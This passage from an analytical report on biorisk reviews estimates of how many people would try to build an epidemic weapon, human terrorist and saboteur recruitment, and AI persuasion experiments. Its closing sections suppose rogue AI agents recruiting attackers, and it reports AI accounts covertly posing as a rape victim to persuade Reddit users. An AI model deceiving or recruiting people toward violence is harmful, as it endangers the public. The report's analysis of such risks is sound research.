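In the survey behind the persistence forecasts, 46 experts and 22 highly rated forecasters also estimated what proportion of various groups would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to make an epidemic weapon, intending to kill more than 10,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which summarises the survey, 78% of the experts had doctorates and more than half had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

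Their answers were much higher than any of the other estimates. According to Righetti, the central answer was about 1 in 100,000 for biology PhDs, with a range from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 30 million. For less specialised people it was 1 in 10 million, with a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million. His main text gives somewhat different ranges. Two people gave figures that implied 1 in 1,000, which would mean 150 people a year among biology PhDs alone.

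Righetti suspects that some respondents misunderstood the question, and he treats the survey as an upper bound. People are also bad at telling tiny probabilities apart. When 11 reviewers later checked his model, he gave them a list of rare events for scale, which put the chance of being struck by lightning in a year at one in a million. By the survey's central answer, a biology PhD is ten times more likely to spend a month on an epidemic weapon than to be struck by lightning in a year. The respondents knew a lot about biology, but few can have had much experience estimating how often people want to commit mass murder.

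### Correcting the sums

Righetti gives two very different sets of estimates. In the appendix, he concludes that 1 person in 1 billion would make a serious attempt in a given year, with a range from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 5 billion. In the main text, he uses higher rates to estimate the risk: 1 in 3.3 million for biology PhDs, 1 in 33 million for science graduates and 1 in 100 million for everyone else. The rate for science graduates is 30 times the appendix's rate for people in general.

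Part of the gap comes from arithmetic mistakes. The main text gives the rate of presidential plots as 32 per 400 million person-years. The appendix gives it as one per 400 million, which is correct, because 32 plots among an average of 175 million adults over 79 years is one per 430 million. The main text's rate for past attempts at biological weapons is also too high. It gives one per 100 million person-years, based on an assumed two relevant cases among science graduates in 30 years. But 20 million graduates over 30 years make 600 million person-years, so the rate should be one per 300 million.

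The main text's figure for science graduates, 0.03 per million, lies midway on a ratio scale between its rounded rates for these two classes, 0.01 and 0.1 per million. Righetti doesn't describe deriving it that way. But if we take the same midpoint of the corrected rates, the answer is about 1 in 360 million, roughly eleven times lower than his figure and nearly three times higher than the appendix's. (The appendix contains a slip of its own. At 1 in 1 billion, 20 million graduates would produce one attempt every 50 years, and not every 25 as it states.)

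The higher rates also conflict with Righetti's own judgements. At a rate of 1 in 33 million, month-long attempts to start an epidemic would be twice as common among science graduates as public mass shootings are among American adults. Righetti thinks such attempts are at least ten times rarer than mass shootings. His rate for biology PhDs is almost the same as the rate of murder-suicide among pilots.

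Multiplying the main text's rates by the number of people in each group gives about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide, or nearly 80 over 30 years. Hadshar found two or three cases in 54 years. Several of the experts Righetti interviewed thought one attempt per generation was plausible.

The higher rates could still be right if most attempts stay hidden. American police forces have no general duty to report the ideologically motivated crimes they prevent, and someone who gives up after two months may never come to their attention. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti they felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over 30 times the public figure. If attempts to start an epidemic were equally under-recorded, Hadshar's count would rise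 to about 75 cases in 54 years, and the main text's rates would look much less extreme.

Ricin may be a poor guide to the number of hidden attempts, since a month of work on a virus leaves more traces than a passing interest in a poison. Dana Priest also found that claims about large numbers of secret terrorist plots tended to come without evidence. The corrected rate of about 1 in 360 million seems the better starting point, but accounting for hidden attempts could change it much more than correcting the arithmetic did. Righetti expects public research to do little to reduce this uncertainty, though government agencies with secret records might do better.

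These differences matter a great deal in the earlier example of ten million capable people over five years.

| Willingness rate | Source | Chance of at least one attempt in 50 million person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | Survey, people other than biology PhDs | 99% |
| 1 in 33 million | Righetti's main text, science graduates | 78% |
| 1 in 360 million | Corrected reference classes | 13% |
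| 1 in 1 billion | Righetti's appendix | 5% |

The corrections also affect whether the pool for this kind of attack is usually empty. With an average of 2.6 people a year worldwide, the pool would be empty in only about 7% of years. If all the main text's rates are eleven times too high, the average falls to about 0.24 and the pool would be empty in nearly 80% of years. The corrected figures therefore support the sceptics' claim for attacks meant to kill tens of thousands, at least while such attacks remain as difficult as they are now.

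### Whether easier attacks attract more people

In the scenario where AI coaches novices, Righetti doubles the number of people willing to attack, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million science graduates and from 0.01 to 0.02 per million other people. He explains in a footnote that if people know AI greatly raises their chance of success, "more people might be willing to try it". These additional people are part of what this report calls the latent pool.

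He uses the same reasoning to set rates for different levels of education. He makes biology PhDs ten times as willing as science graduates and 30 times as willing as everyone else, partly because they are more aware that the option exists. They are also more likely to succeed. Someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success has less reason to begin than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance.

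This need not contradict Amodei's view that skilled people are less inclined to attack, because Amodei is talking about the wish to kill, while Righetti's rate counts people who make an attempt. A disturbed person with no scientific training may want a massacre more than any biologist does but never consider causing an epidemic, because it looks impossible. Four of Righetti's reviewers expected people with technical degrees to be less prone to radicalisation, partly because they are better off, and two argued the opposite. Another reviewer rejected the idea that people with PhDs could be 30 times as willing as people without a science degree.

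If perceived ease explains much of the gap between PhDs and other graduates, assuming that willingness only doubles may be too cautious. An AI system that gave other graduates nearly the same chance of success as PhDs would remove much of the reason for the tenfold difference, and these graduates' willingness could rise several-fold. If it rose tenfold, as did everyone else's, Righetti's estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic with AI would be about 4.7% instead of roughly 1%.

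There is little direct evidence for an effect of either size. Righetti cites research that found the rate of mass shootings in the United States to be four to six times that of the rest of the world. This is consistent with the idea that easy access to weapons turns more people into attackers, but the United States differs from other countries in many ways besides guns. Three reviewers considered or brought up raising the willingness rate for the AI scenario, and at least one decided against it as too speculative. Another expected more people to try in every group, with the largest increase among science graduates.

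Willingness to attack also changes for reasons unrelated to how easy an attack is. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, and people with no connection to a group carried out half of them. Righetti thinks heavy media coverage of a new virus might similarly inspire several attempts at once. But Covid-19 does not appear to have made the Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons.

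### The risk with and without AI

One group in Righetti's model is the 20 million science graduates with enough money. He estimates that 1% of them could do the laboratory work and that 26% of those would overcome the practical obstacles, which leaves 52,000 people. At 0.03 willing people per million, the chance that one of them releases a virus in a given year is 0.16%. He gives each release a 20% chance of killing at least 10,000 people, so the chance of an attack that deadly from this group is about 0.03% a year.

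In his main AI scenario, the share of graduates who could do the laboratory work rises from 1% to 11%, and AI also helps with planning. With willingness doubled, graduates contribute about 0.7% a year to the risk of an epidemic. When he includes biology PhDs and everyone else, the total risk of an epidemic from a lone actor in his simulations is 0.15% a year without AI (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% with it (0.15% to 12.75%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

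The number of capable people rises elevenfold in this scenario, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because he assumes the newly capable people are less willing than biology PhDs. Without the doubling of willingness, the risk with AI would be about 0.7%. Nearly half of the increase therefore comes from more people wanting to try, and the rest from more people being able to.

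The next table repeats the calculation with different willingness rates. It multiplies Righetti's central figures directly, which closely reproduces his simulated results. Every row assumes, as he does, that AI doubles willingness among people without a biology PhD.

| Willingness rates | Yearly risk without AI | Yearly risk with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's main text | 0.16% | 1.1% | 7-fold |
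| Eleven times lower, except for biology PhDs | 0.12% | 0.32% | 2.6-fold |
| Eleven times lower for everyone | 0.015% | 0.11% | 7-fold |
| Appendix rate of 1 in 1 billion for everyone | 0.0025% | 0.044% | 18-fold |

Correcting the rates for graduates and the general public hardly changes the risk without AI, because biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of it in the original model. The correction does remove most of the risk that AI adds. If the PhDs' rate is also eleven times too high, Righetti's 14,000 expected deaths a year with AI would fall to about 1,300, less than a quarter of the number that terrorists killed worldwide in 2025. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the rate for PhDs, and the only evidence for that rate is the Ivins case, a plausible argument about ease and a survey that Righetti distrusts. Transformer found that most of the biosecurity experts it interviewed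 were still more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices, which is at least consistent with giving PhDs a higher rate.

The 11 reviewers, six experts and five forecasters, broadly agreed with Righetti's totals. Their median estimates were 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it. But they had read a draft containing his numbers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Even so, the median forecaster estimated a willingness rate among science graduates about three times higher than his.

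Larger panels have estimated the total risk without seeing his figures. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

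Taken literally, those answers imply that the estimate for 2028 should now be 1.5%. But *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a newer survey of 77 forecasters and experts, conducted after o3's result. The respondents' median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. Half of the answers lay between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold spread.

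The panel then learned the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The three main tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those with only the internet. The panel had expected 27% and 12%, respectively. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, nine raised it and the rest did not change it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result is a poor guide to what novices could do with the models available at the end of 2026.

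Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to estimate the risk if a future trial found that AI raised novices' success from 5% to 25%. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so the forecasters expected a fivefold increase in novices' success to only about double the risk. Something other than skill may limit attacks, as sceptics might argue, but much of the risk may also come from experts who do not need the help or from laboratory accidents, which count as human-caused outbreaks under the panel's definition. Neither of these risks would increase much if novices became more skilled.

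Neither these newer forecasts nor recent risk models give a separate figure for willingness. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) multiplies the rate of attempts by their chance of success and the harm they would cause, but leaves open whether AI planning help raises the rate of attempts or only their success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar formula, in which N is the number of attacks a year, but gives no value for N for biological attacks.

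## What human recruiters have achieved online

Risk models mostly treat the number of willing people as fixed, but recruiters try to change it. Islamic State planners, FBI informants and Russian intelligence officers have all drawn people, many of them strangers they met online, into serious crimes. Their record is the closest available evidence of what a persistent AI recruiter could do.

### Radical opinions and violent acts

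Far more people approve of terrorism than commit it. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) describe two pyramids, one of opinion and one of action. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through sympathisers and people who think the cause justifies violence, to people who feel a personal duty to commit it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and lawbreakers, to terrorists who attack civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and someone near the top of one may be at the bottom of the other.

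Polls suggest that at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain think suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam is often or sometimes justified. That comes to about 50,000 adults in each country, of whom perhaps a few hundred have acted. McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that 99% of people with radical ideas never act, but they don't specify a period. Righetti's figure of one in 6,300 supporters joining a jihadist group looks much lower, but it covers a single year and uses a broader definition of support.

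Similar gaps between thought and action exist outside politics. McCauley and Moskalenko cite research in which about 45% of college students reported suicidal thoughts but only 5% ever attempted suicide. They also cite a survey in which as many as 91% of respondents had thought about killing somebody.

If a recruiter raised the share of radicals who act from 1% to 2%, the number of attackers would double without anyone's opinions changing. A recruiter also does not have to start with radicals. McCauley and Moskalenko say many people join in violence without radical ideas, out of love for a friend or a wish for status, revenge or escape. Marc Sageman studied 172 jihadists and found that family and friendship ties were central to how they became involved. A stranger on the internet would have to build such ties.

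It's also unclear whether the inactive 99% lack motive. Humam al-Balawi wrote violent jihadist posts for months but did not act until Jordanian intelligence, which thought he was working for it, sent him to Pakistan. He then blew himself up at a CIA base in Afghanistan. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motivation why so few radicals act. Mueller and Stewart would reply that anyone can find a crowd to attack. But a person may also need somebody to tell him that it is time to act.

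A recruiter creates willingness if the person would otherwise never have tried to attack, and finds it if the person would have tried anyway. Many real cases fall between the two. For example, a recruiter who offers a weapon or a plan to someone in the latent pool can turn that person into an attacker without changing what he wants.

### Islamic State planners

As travel to Syria became harder, a few Islamic State operatives began coaching sympathisers in Western countries by encrypted message. Seamus Hughes and Alexander Meleagrou-Hitchens of George Washington University studied the American cases in *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State’s Virtual Entrepreneurs* (Combating Terrorism Center, 2017), using court records and interviews with officials, lawyers and reporters. Of 38 Islamic State-inspired plots and attacks in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017,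 at least eight involved a remote planner, and thirteen people took part in those eight. Planners also had a role in six other terrorism cases, some involving travel to join the group.

The share was higher in Europe. In *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe*, Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal (2016) also examined 38 plots, from 2014 to October 2016, and found online instruction in 19. They still thought it was too early to speak of a new paradigm in recruitment.

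Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens called remote planning a "game changer". Seven months later, John Mueller replied in the Combating Terrorism Center's journal that remote planning had mostly failed. He reviewed seven of the eight American plots, leaving out the case of a man who had mainly run social media accounts and put recruits in touch with planners. The account below draws on both articles.

| Plotters | Signs of willingness apart from the planner's guidance | FBI involvement | Outcome |
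|---|---|---|---|
| Munir Abdulkader, Ohio | Praised the Islamic State online, wanted to go to Syria and contacted the planner himself | Informant joined the plot | Arrest |
| Elton Simpson and Nadir Soofi, Texas | Simpson had tried to join the Somali group al-Shabaab in 2009 | Undercover agent exchanged messages with at least one of them | One guard wounded, both attackers dead |
| Usaamah Rahim and two others, New England | Unclear | Surveillance | Rahim died confronting officers with a knife |
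| Munther Saleh and Fareed Mumuni, New York | Saleh asked the planner to approve an attack Mumuni already had in mind | Tip from a source | Mumuni stabbed an agent, whose body armour protected him |
| Justin Sullivan, North Carolina | Had murdered a neighbour six months before his arrest | Undercover agent posed as a recruit | Arrest |
| Emanuel Lutchman, New York | Wanted to join the Islamic State in Libya and looked up the planner's contact details | Three informants posed as accomplices | Arrest |
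| Mohamed Jalloh, Virginia | Had travelled to Africa hoping to join the Islamic State | The planner unknowingly introduced him to an informant | Arrest |

None of these plots killed anyone except the plotters. Only the Texas pair, who opened fire outside a contest for cartoons of Muhammad, launched the attack they had planned.

At least six of the seven rows describe someone who had shown an interest in violence or in joining a violent group, so the planners were mostly finding willing people. The planners did change what some of these recruits were willing to do. Abdulkader and Lutchman both wanted to fight abroad, and planners steered them towards attacks at home. Abdulkader's prosecutor said that Junaid Hussain, the British planner in his case, "helped push him to a different course". For America, that created a domestic attacker, although it did not make a peaceful man violent.

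Planners did not always succeed. In 2014 Hussain and a colleague asked Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton, a Minnesota man who had been debating with Islamic State members online, to carry out an attack, but he refused. His refusal is public only because prosecutors later charged him with lying about the contact.

Coached attacks in Europe killed few people. Mueller found one fatal case in which coaching clearly mattered, the murder of an 85-year-old priest in northern France by two teenagers. A planner may also have influenced a man who killed two people at a policeman's home near Paris. A third possible case is Amedy Coulibaly, who killed a policewoman and four hostages in January 2015, but he had belonged to a jihadist network that dated back to 2003 and had little need for a coach. These three cases account for eight deaths. Two cells trained by the Islamic State and the driver who attacked a crowd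 in Nice caused the vast majority of deaths from terrorism in Europe between 2014 and 2016.

Mullins (2017), in *Lone-actor vs. Remote-Controlled Jihadi Terrorism*, found a similar pattern in attacks across Western Europe, North America and Australia between January 2012 and March 2017. Remotely guided attackers killed slightly fewer people on average than lone actors and autonomous groups. Attackers with an organisation's training and money were by far the deadliest, though the police stopped them most often. The small difference between guided attackers and lone actors may mean little, since the Nice attack alone would have raised the lone actors' average considerably.

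GNET's *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation* (2022) found a similar pattern in a larger database, which covers 439 perpetrators of 245 jihadist attacks, completed or thwarted, in eight Western countries between 2014 and 2021. More than half had radicalised through offline networks. They were three times as likely to complete an attack as people who had radicalised online, and 18 times as lethal. Much of the difference in lethality comes from a few very deadly attacks by trained cells, such as the one on Paris in November 2015. The difference in completion rates depends on which thwarted plots GNET included, because the database has every publicly known completed attack but only a sample of thwarted plots. Sorting people into the two groups is also difficult. *Countering Violent Extremism Online and Offline* (2017) quotes research by Paul Gill and colleagues that found "no easy offline versus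 online violent radicalization dichotomy".

Most of Mueller's criticisms concern the quality of the help that online planners gave their recruits. Islamic State planners spent 17 months on a small group in India, and a criminal network supplied the group with two rusty pistols and 20 unusable bullets. Another recruit was supposed to drive into a crowd but used an axe because he had no driving licence. The planners could not see how incompetent their recruits were, knew little about local conditions and often gave bad advice. But these recruits had agreed to attack. The planners seem to have been much worse at teaching recruits than at persuading them, and an AI system might not have the same weaknesses as a teacher.

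These plots were also easy to infiltrate. A planner and a recruit who don't know each other have to meet somewhere public online before they can move to an encrypted app, and the FBI was watching those places. Five of Mueller's seven cases involved an informant or undercover agent as well as the planner, so it's often impossible to say whose encouragement kept the plot going. Lutchman had one planner abroad and three informants around him, and the informants gave him $40 for a machete and other supplies.

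The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *"Virtual Planners" in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (2018) takes remote planning more seriously, describing it as an innovation that the Islamic State adopted once border controls and military pressure had made it hard to send trained fighters home. On that account, planners were a second-best substitute for training camps, so their low death toll is to be expected. Hegghammer (2016), in *The Future of Jihadism in Europe*, gives recruiters more weight. He forecast that attack plots in Europe might reach progressively higher peaks over the following decade, and one of his four reasons was that he expected the number of "jihadi entrepreneurs" to grow. If he's right that the supply of recruiters limits the number of plots, cheap AI recruiters could matter a great deal.

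Four of the most influential planners died in 2015 and 2016, and a fifth ended up in custody. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens counted six American plots involving a planner in 2015 and only one in 2016. The drop is consistent with planners having produced plots that would not otherwise have happened. But the Islamic State was losing territory and prestige in the same months, and some of the 2016 cases had probably not yet reached court when they counted.

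### FBI stings

In a sting, an informant or undercover agent pretends to be a fellow extremist and often supplies the plan, the money and a fake weapon, so the target believes an attack has become easy. Stings therefore unintentionally test the latent pool of people who might attack if it were easier, using a recruiter who is patient, well funded and able to meet them in person.

Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk (2015), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases*, checked 580 American terrorism prosecutions for signs of entrapment. According to BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis*, 317 of them (55%) involved an informant or undercover agent, and most of those 317 showed signs of entrapment. The journalist Trevor Aaronson had earlier counted 158 defendants charged after stings, and judged that an agent provocateur working for the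 FBI had instigated the plots of 49 of them (31%).

We cannot tell from these totals how many defendants agreed to mass killing, because a terrorism prosecution may concern money or travel, and a plot may have a single intended victim. Some defendants certainly did agree to it. In November 2010 Mohamed Osman Mohamud, a 19-year-old student in Portland, Oregon, dialled a number that he thought would set off a van bomb beside thousands of people at a Christmas tree lighting, though he could still have backed out. The bomb was a dummy that undercover agents had built.

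Mohamud had written for jihadist publications before he met the agents, and a jury rejected his claim of entrapment. The FBI is more likely to have created James Cromitie's willingness to attack. In 2009 he and three other men from Newburgh, New York, left what they believed were bombs outside two synagogues. An informant had spent months trying to persuade Cromitie and offered him as much as $250,000. The judge who sentenced him said that only the government could have made a terrorist out of him.

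Human Rights Watch drew the same conclusion about FBI operations more generally. Norris (2019) quotes its finding that some had turned law-abiding people into terrorists by facilitating or inventing "the target’s willingness to act". Facilitating means helping a person who already has some willingness, while inventing means producing it.

Entrapment claims have nearly always failed in American courts. *Accounting for the (Almost Complete) Failure of the Entrapment Defense* (2019) starts from that fact and draws on 37 interviews with people who knew particular cases well. Norris (2020), in *How Entrapment Still Matters*, found that the claims still contributed to some acquittals, hung juries and unexpectedly light sentences.

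The convictions don't prove that the defendants were willing all along. An entrapment defence fails if the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime, and prosecutors can use earlier statements to show that he was. Aziz (2023), who compiled 646 federal terrorism cases against Muslims between 2001 and 2021, describes how prosecutors used defendants' old social media posts as evidence of predisposition even when an informant had developed and led the plot. If 99% of people with radical ideas never act, an extreme post is very weak evidence that its author would have attacked anyone.

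Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk propose a better test. Courts would ask how likely the defendant realistically was to commit an offence without the government's prompting. The answer would also show whether the government created his willingness or found it, but usually nobody can know it. A man who presses the button for an undercover agent might have pressed it for a real terrorist, as the FBI would say, but in most American towns no real terrorist was going to give him the chance.

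So the stings are fairly strong evidence that there are latent attackers, and that patient encouragement and ready-made means can lead some of them to attempt mass murder. They are poor evidence of how many such people there are, because the FBI chose its targets, often for what they had already said, and the prosecutions leave out everyone who heard an informant's proposal and turned it down.

### Paid saboteurs in Europe

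Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian intelligence officers and their intermediaries have recruited people in European countries for arson, vandalism and other sabotage by offering them money, often over the messaging app Telegram. Many recruits seem to have had no political motive, and some did not know they were working for Russia.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and the think tank GLOBSEC published a count of these operations in September 2025. Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, reports that they found 110 incidents, 89 of them successful and 21 prevented by the authorities. The researchers identified 131 people involved, at least 35 of them with criminal records. Most were men in their thirties from former Soviet countries who were in difficult circumstances, and money was the main incentive. Recruiters also worked through prisons, criminal groups,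 relatives and friends, so online recruitment does not account for all of these cases.

The Insider's *Number of Russia-linked hybrid attacks in Europe has increased sharply since mid-2025* reports that an update added 41 incidents in five months to the original 110 and raised the number of identified perpetrators to 172. The rate rose from about two or three incidents a month to about eight, though better detection may explain part of the rise. A separate dataset in *Russia's low-level agents* covers 145 people active between 2022 and 2025 and shows that Russia quite often used the same people again, who are presumably easier to persuade after a first job.

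The 81% success rate looks much higher than that of the Islamic State's planners, but the jobs were easier. *Russia's Crime Terror Nexus* describes most of the acts as arson or vandalism. In September 2025, Serbian police arrested 11 members of a group that had travelled around Europe to stir up ethnic and religious tension. ICCT lists pouring green paint over Jewish sites among the group's actions. The authorities also don't always disclose the plots they stop, which makes the success rate look higher than it is.

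Pay rose with the seriousness of the crime, from a few dollars for graffiti to $10,000 for more serious acts, according to Charter97's (2026) summary of a report by the British defence institute RUSI. Fosse 107's *How Russia is using disposable agents from Ukraine to sabotage Europe* adds that recruiters also looked for people on gaming sites, and that the report described teenagers, migrants and former Soviet servicemen as especially vulnerable.

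In these cases the recruiters created willingness, at least in one sense. A man who burns down a warehouse for a few thousand euros would almost certainly not have done it for nothing. But he may already have been willing to commit crimes for money, in which case the Russian recruiters only found that willingness.

The record doesn't establish whether paid recruits who will burn buildings would also kill crowds. The counts cover jobs that people did or attempted, but not those they turned down. Russia may also seldom have asked for more than property damage. Kinga Redlowska, a co-author of the report, explains in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that even failed or low-impact attacks serve Russian aims by creating fear and tying up the security services. A massacre would bring a much greater risk of retaliation. Some recruiters have sought killings,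 however. An investigation by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, covers recruitment for murder as well as for sabotage and arson.

### The people who said no

None of these three records includes the number of people the recruiters approached, so we can't calculate a conversion rate from them.

The thirteen Americans in the planners' eight plots would be 10% of the people approached if the planners had tried 130, and 0.1% if they had tried 13,000. Several of the thirteen shouldn't be counted in either rate, because they contacted the planner first or joined through a friend. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens describe only one refusal, Ali-Skelton's. There were surely others, but people who ignore a message from a terrorist rarely appear in court records.

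In OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian defence research centre, gives his impression of online recruitment for sabotage. He calls mass recruitment over social media "trash fishing" because so few approaches succeed, but says it costs very little. OCCRP thinks there are probably many more recruitment efforts for every case that ends in a conviction. A recruiter who can send thousands of messages for almost nothing does not need many of them to succeed, although each one is another chance for somebody to tell the police.

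Even if we knew the conversion rate, we could not tell from it how many attackers a recruiter had added, because some recruits would have attacked anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recruiter contacts 1,000 sympathisers and ten attempt an attack, a conversion rate of 1%. If six of the ten would have tried without him, he has added only four attackers. If recruiters pick out the people who already seem most dangerous, as planners and the FBI both did, the conversion rate will exaggerate their influence. Measuring that influence properly would require assigning similar people at random to hear from a terrorist recruiter or not, which nobody could ethically do. Persuasion experiments can use random assignment, but they measure opinions or harmless choices, which predict violence badly.

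Counting conversions could also understate a planner's influence, because he may inspire people he never speaks to. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens think that the planners' fame motivated many followers, and those followers would not count as conversions.

### Recruiting for larger attacks

Some recruits were willing to kill many people. Mohamud tried to bomb a crowd, and Sullivan spoke of killing up to 1,000, although he was preparing a shooting with an estimated 25 to 50 victims. So a handler can find, and perhaps sometimes create, people who will try to kill tens or hundreds. No recruiter in these cases is known to have asked anyone to kill tens of thousands, so we have no direct evidence of how people would respond. Kurzman's evidence that few Muslims answered even al-Qaeda's ordinary appeals suggests that most would refuse.

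The recruits also had little time to lose interest. Lutchman first wrote to his planner in December 2015, and the FBI arrested him later that month. An attempt to cause an epidemic would probably take many months, and by Righetti's estimates most people would give up in that time. Mullins thinks that guidance "almost certainly makes a difference" to people's willingness to attack, but he was writing about attacks with vehicles, knives and simple bombs, which need far less patience.

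Recruits' lack of skill is a further difficulty. The people who answered the planners were mostly young, isolated or troubled, and Lutchman had spent most of the previous ten years in prison. A recruiter who wanted an epidemic would have to find competent people or make up for recruits' incompetence from a distance, and the planners managed neither. Better technical advice could ease this problem, but it would not give recruits the hands-on practice that Mullins and Mueller both consider irreplaceable.

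The planners' followers believed that they were real members of a real army, and often asked them for religious approval. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens expected planners to lose credibility if the Islamic State lost its territory. A recruiter with no organisation would have to earn or fake the same authority, which would be hard.

Payment is probably the recruiting method that would carry over least to mass-casualty attacks. A saboteur expects to go home and spend the money, which is no use to someone who dies in the attack. But the European cases also show how a recruiter could get around a shortage of willing killers by concealing the purpose of the work. In July 2024 parcels caught fire at freight depots in Leipzig, Birmingham and near Warsaw, and Western officials suspected that Russia had been preparing to attack cargo flights. Someone could agree to post such a parcel without knowing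 that it was meant to bring down an aircraft. Nobody knows how much of a larger attack a recruiter could divide into errands like that, and people doing the more dangerous parts would have more reason to ask what they were for.

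## Whether AI agents could enlarge the pool

A human recruiter can handle only a limited number of people, because winning a stranger's trust can take weeks and recruits need attention afterwards. An AI agent could hold thousands of recruiting conversations at once, in any language, for as long as people kept answering.

AI agents could increase the number of attempts by persuading unwilling people, finding people who are already willing, keeping a wavering person committed for months, or using paid or deceived helpers who do not know the purpose of their work. Researchers have tested persuasion in large experiments, but the evidence on the other three methods is limited and mostly indirect.

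### Persuading people who are not willing

The best comparison of AI and human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI model or a human, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

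| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal, compared with control |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 to 14 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent hours preparing, and the best could win £1,000. The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

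The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or a professional canvasser about Save the Children and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. One conversation would therefore do little to sustain a project that takes most of a year, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

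*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a longer period of influence on 3,160 people. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation.

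A recruiting agent would face the same choice between hiding its purpose and waiting for chances to bring it up, which barely worked, and arguing openly with people who can leave whenever they like. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. A recruiting agent might raise its subject more often than their chatbot did, but that would also make the agent easier to notice.

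Some experiments may understate how persuasive AI can be, because researchers usually have to be honest with their participants. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, describes an exception in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, and changed minds more often than about 98% of real users. But the forum's users had asked for counterarguments, unlike people approached by a recruiter.

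### How far opinions and donations are from killing

No study has measured whether a chatbot can make a peaceful person willing to kill. Someone who attempts a massacre risks death or life in prison and has to overcome what is, for most people, their strongest moral objection, while someone who gives away an extra 21 pence of a bonus they have just received loses almost nothing. Linch doubts that the donation result would apply even to ordinary charitable giving, because the sums were so small.

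In another experiment with a real charity, talking to an AI or to another person did not change how much people chose to give. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The advisers were meant to help people decide, not to persuade them to give, so this is weak evidence about a determined persuader. But it does suggest that people can enjoy talking to an AI without doing anything differently.

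Conspiracy theories are closer to extremism than tax policy is, and AI can promote them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Telling the model to say only accurate things made it much less persuasive when arguing for the conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for them. A persistent rogue agent running on an uncensored model would have neither the accuracy instruction nor the tendency to refuse.

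Even in that study, the people an AI had misled wrote much the same mock social media posts as before. A later correction also reversed the change in belief, although a recruiter would try to prevent one.

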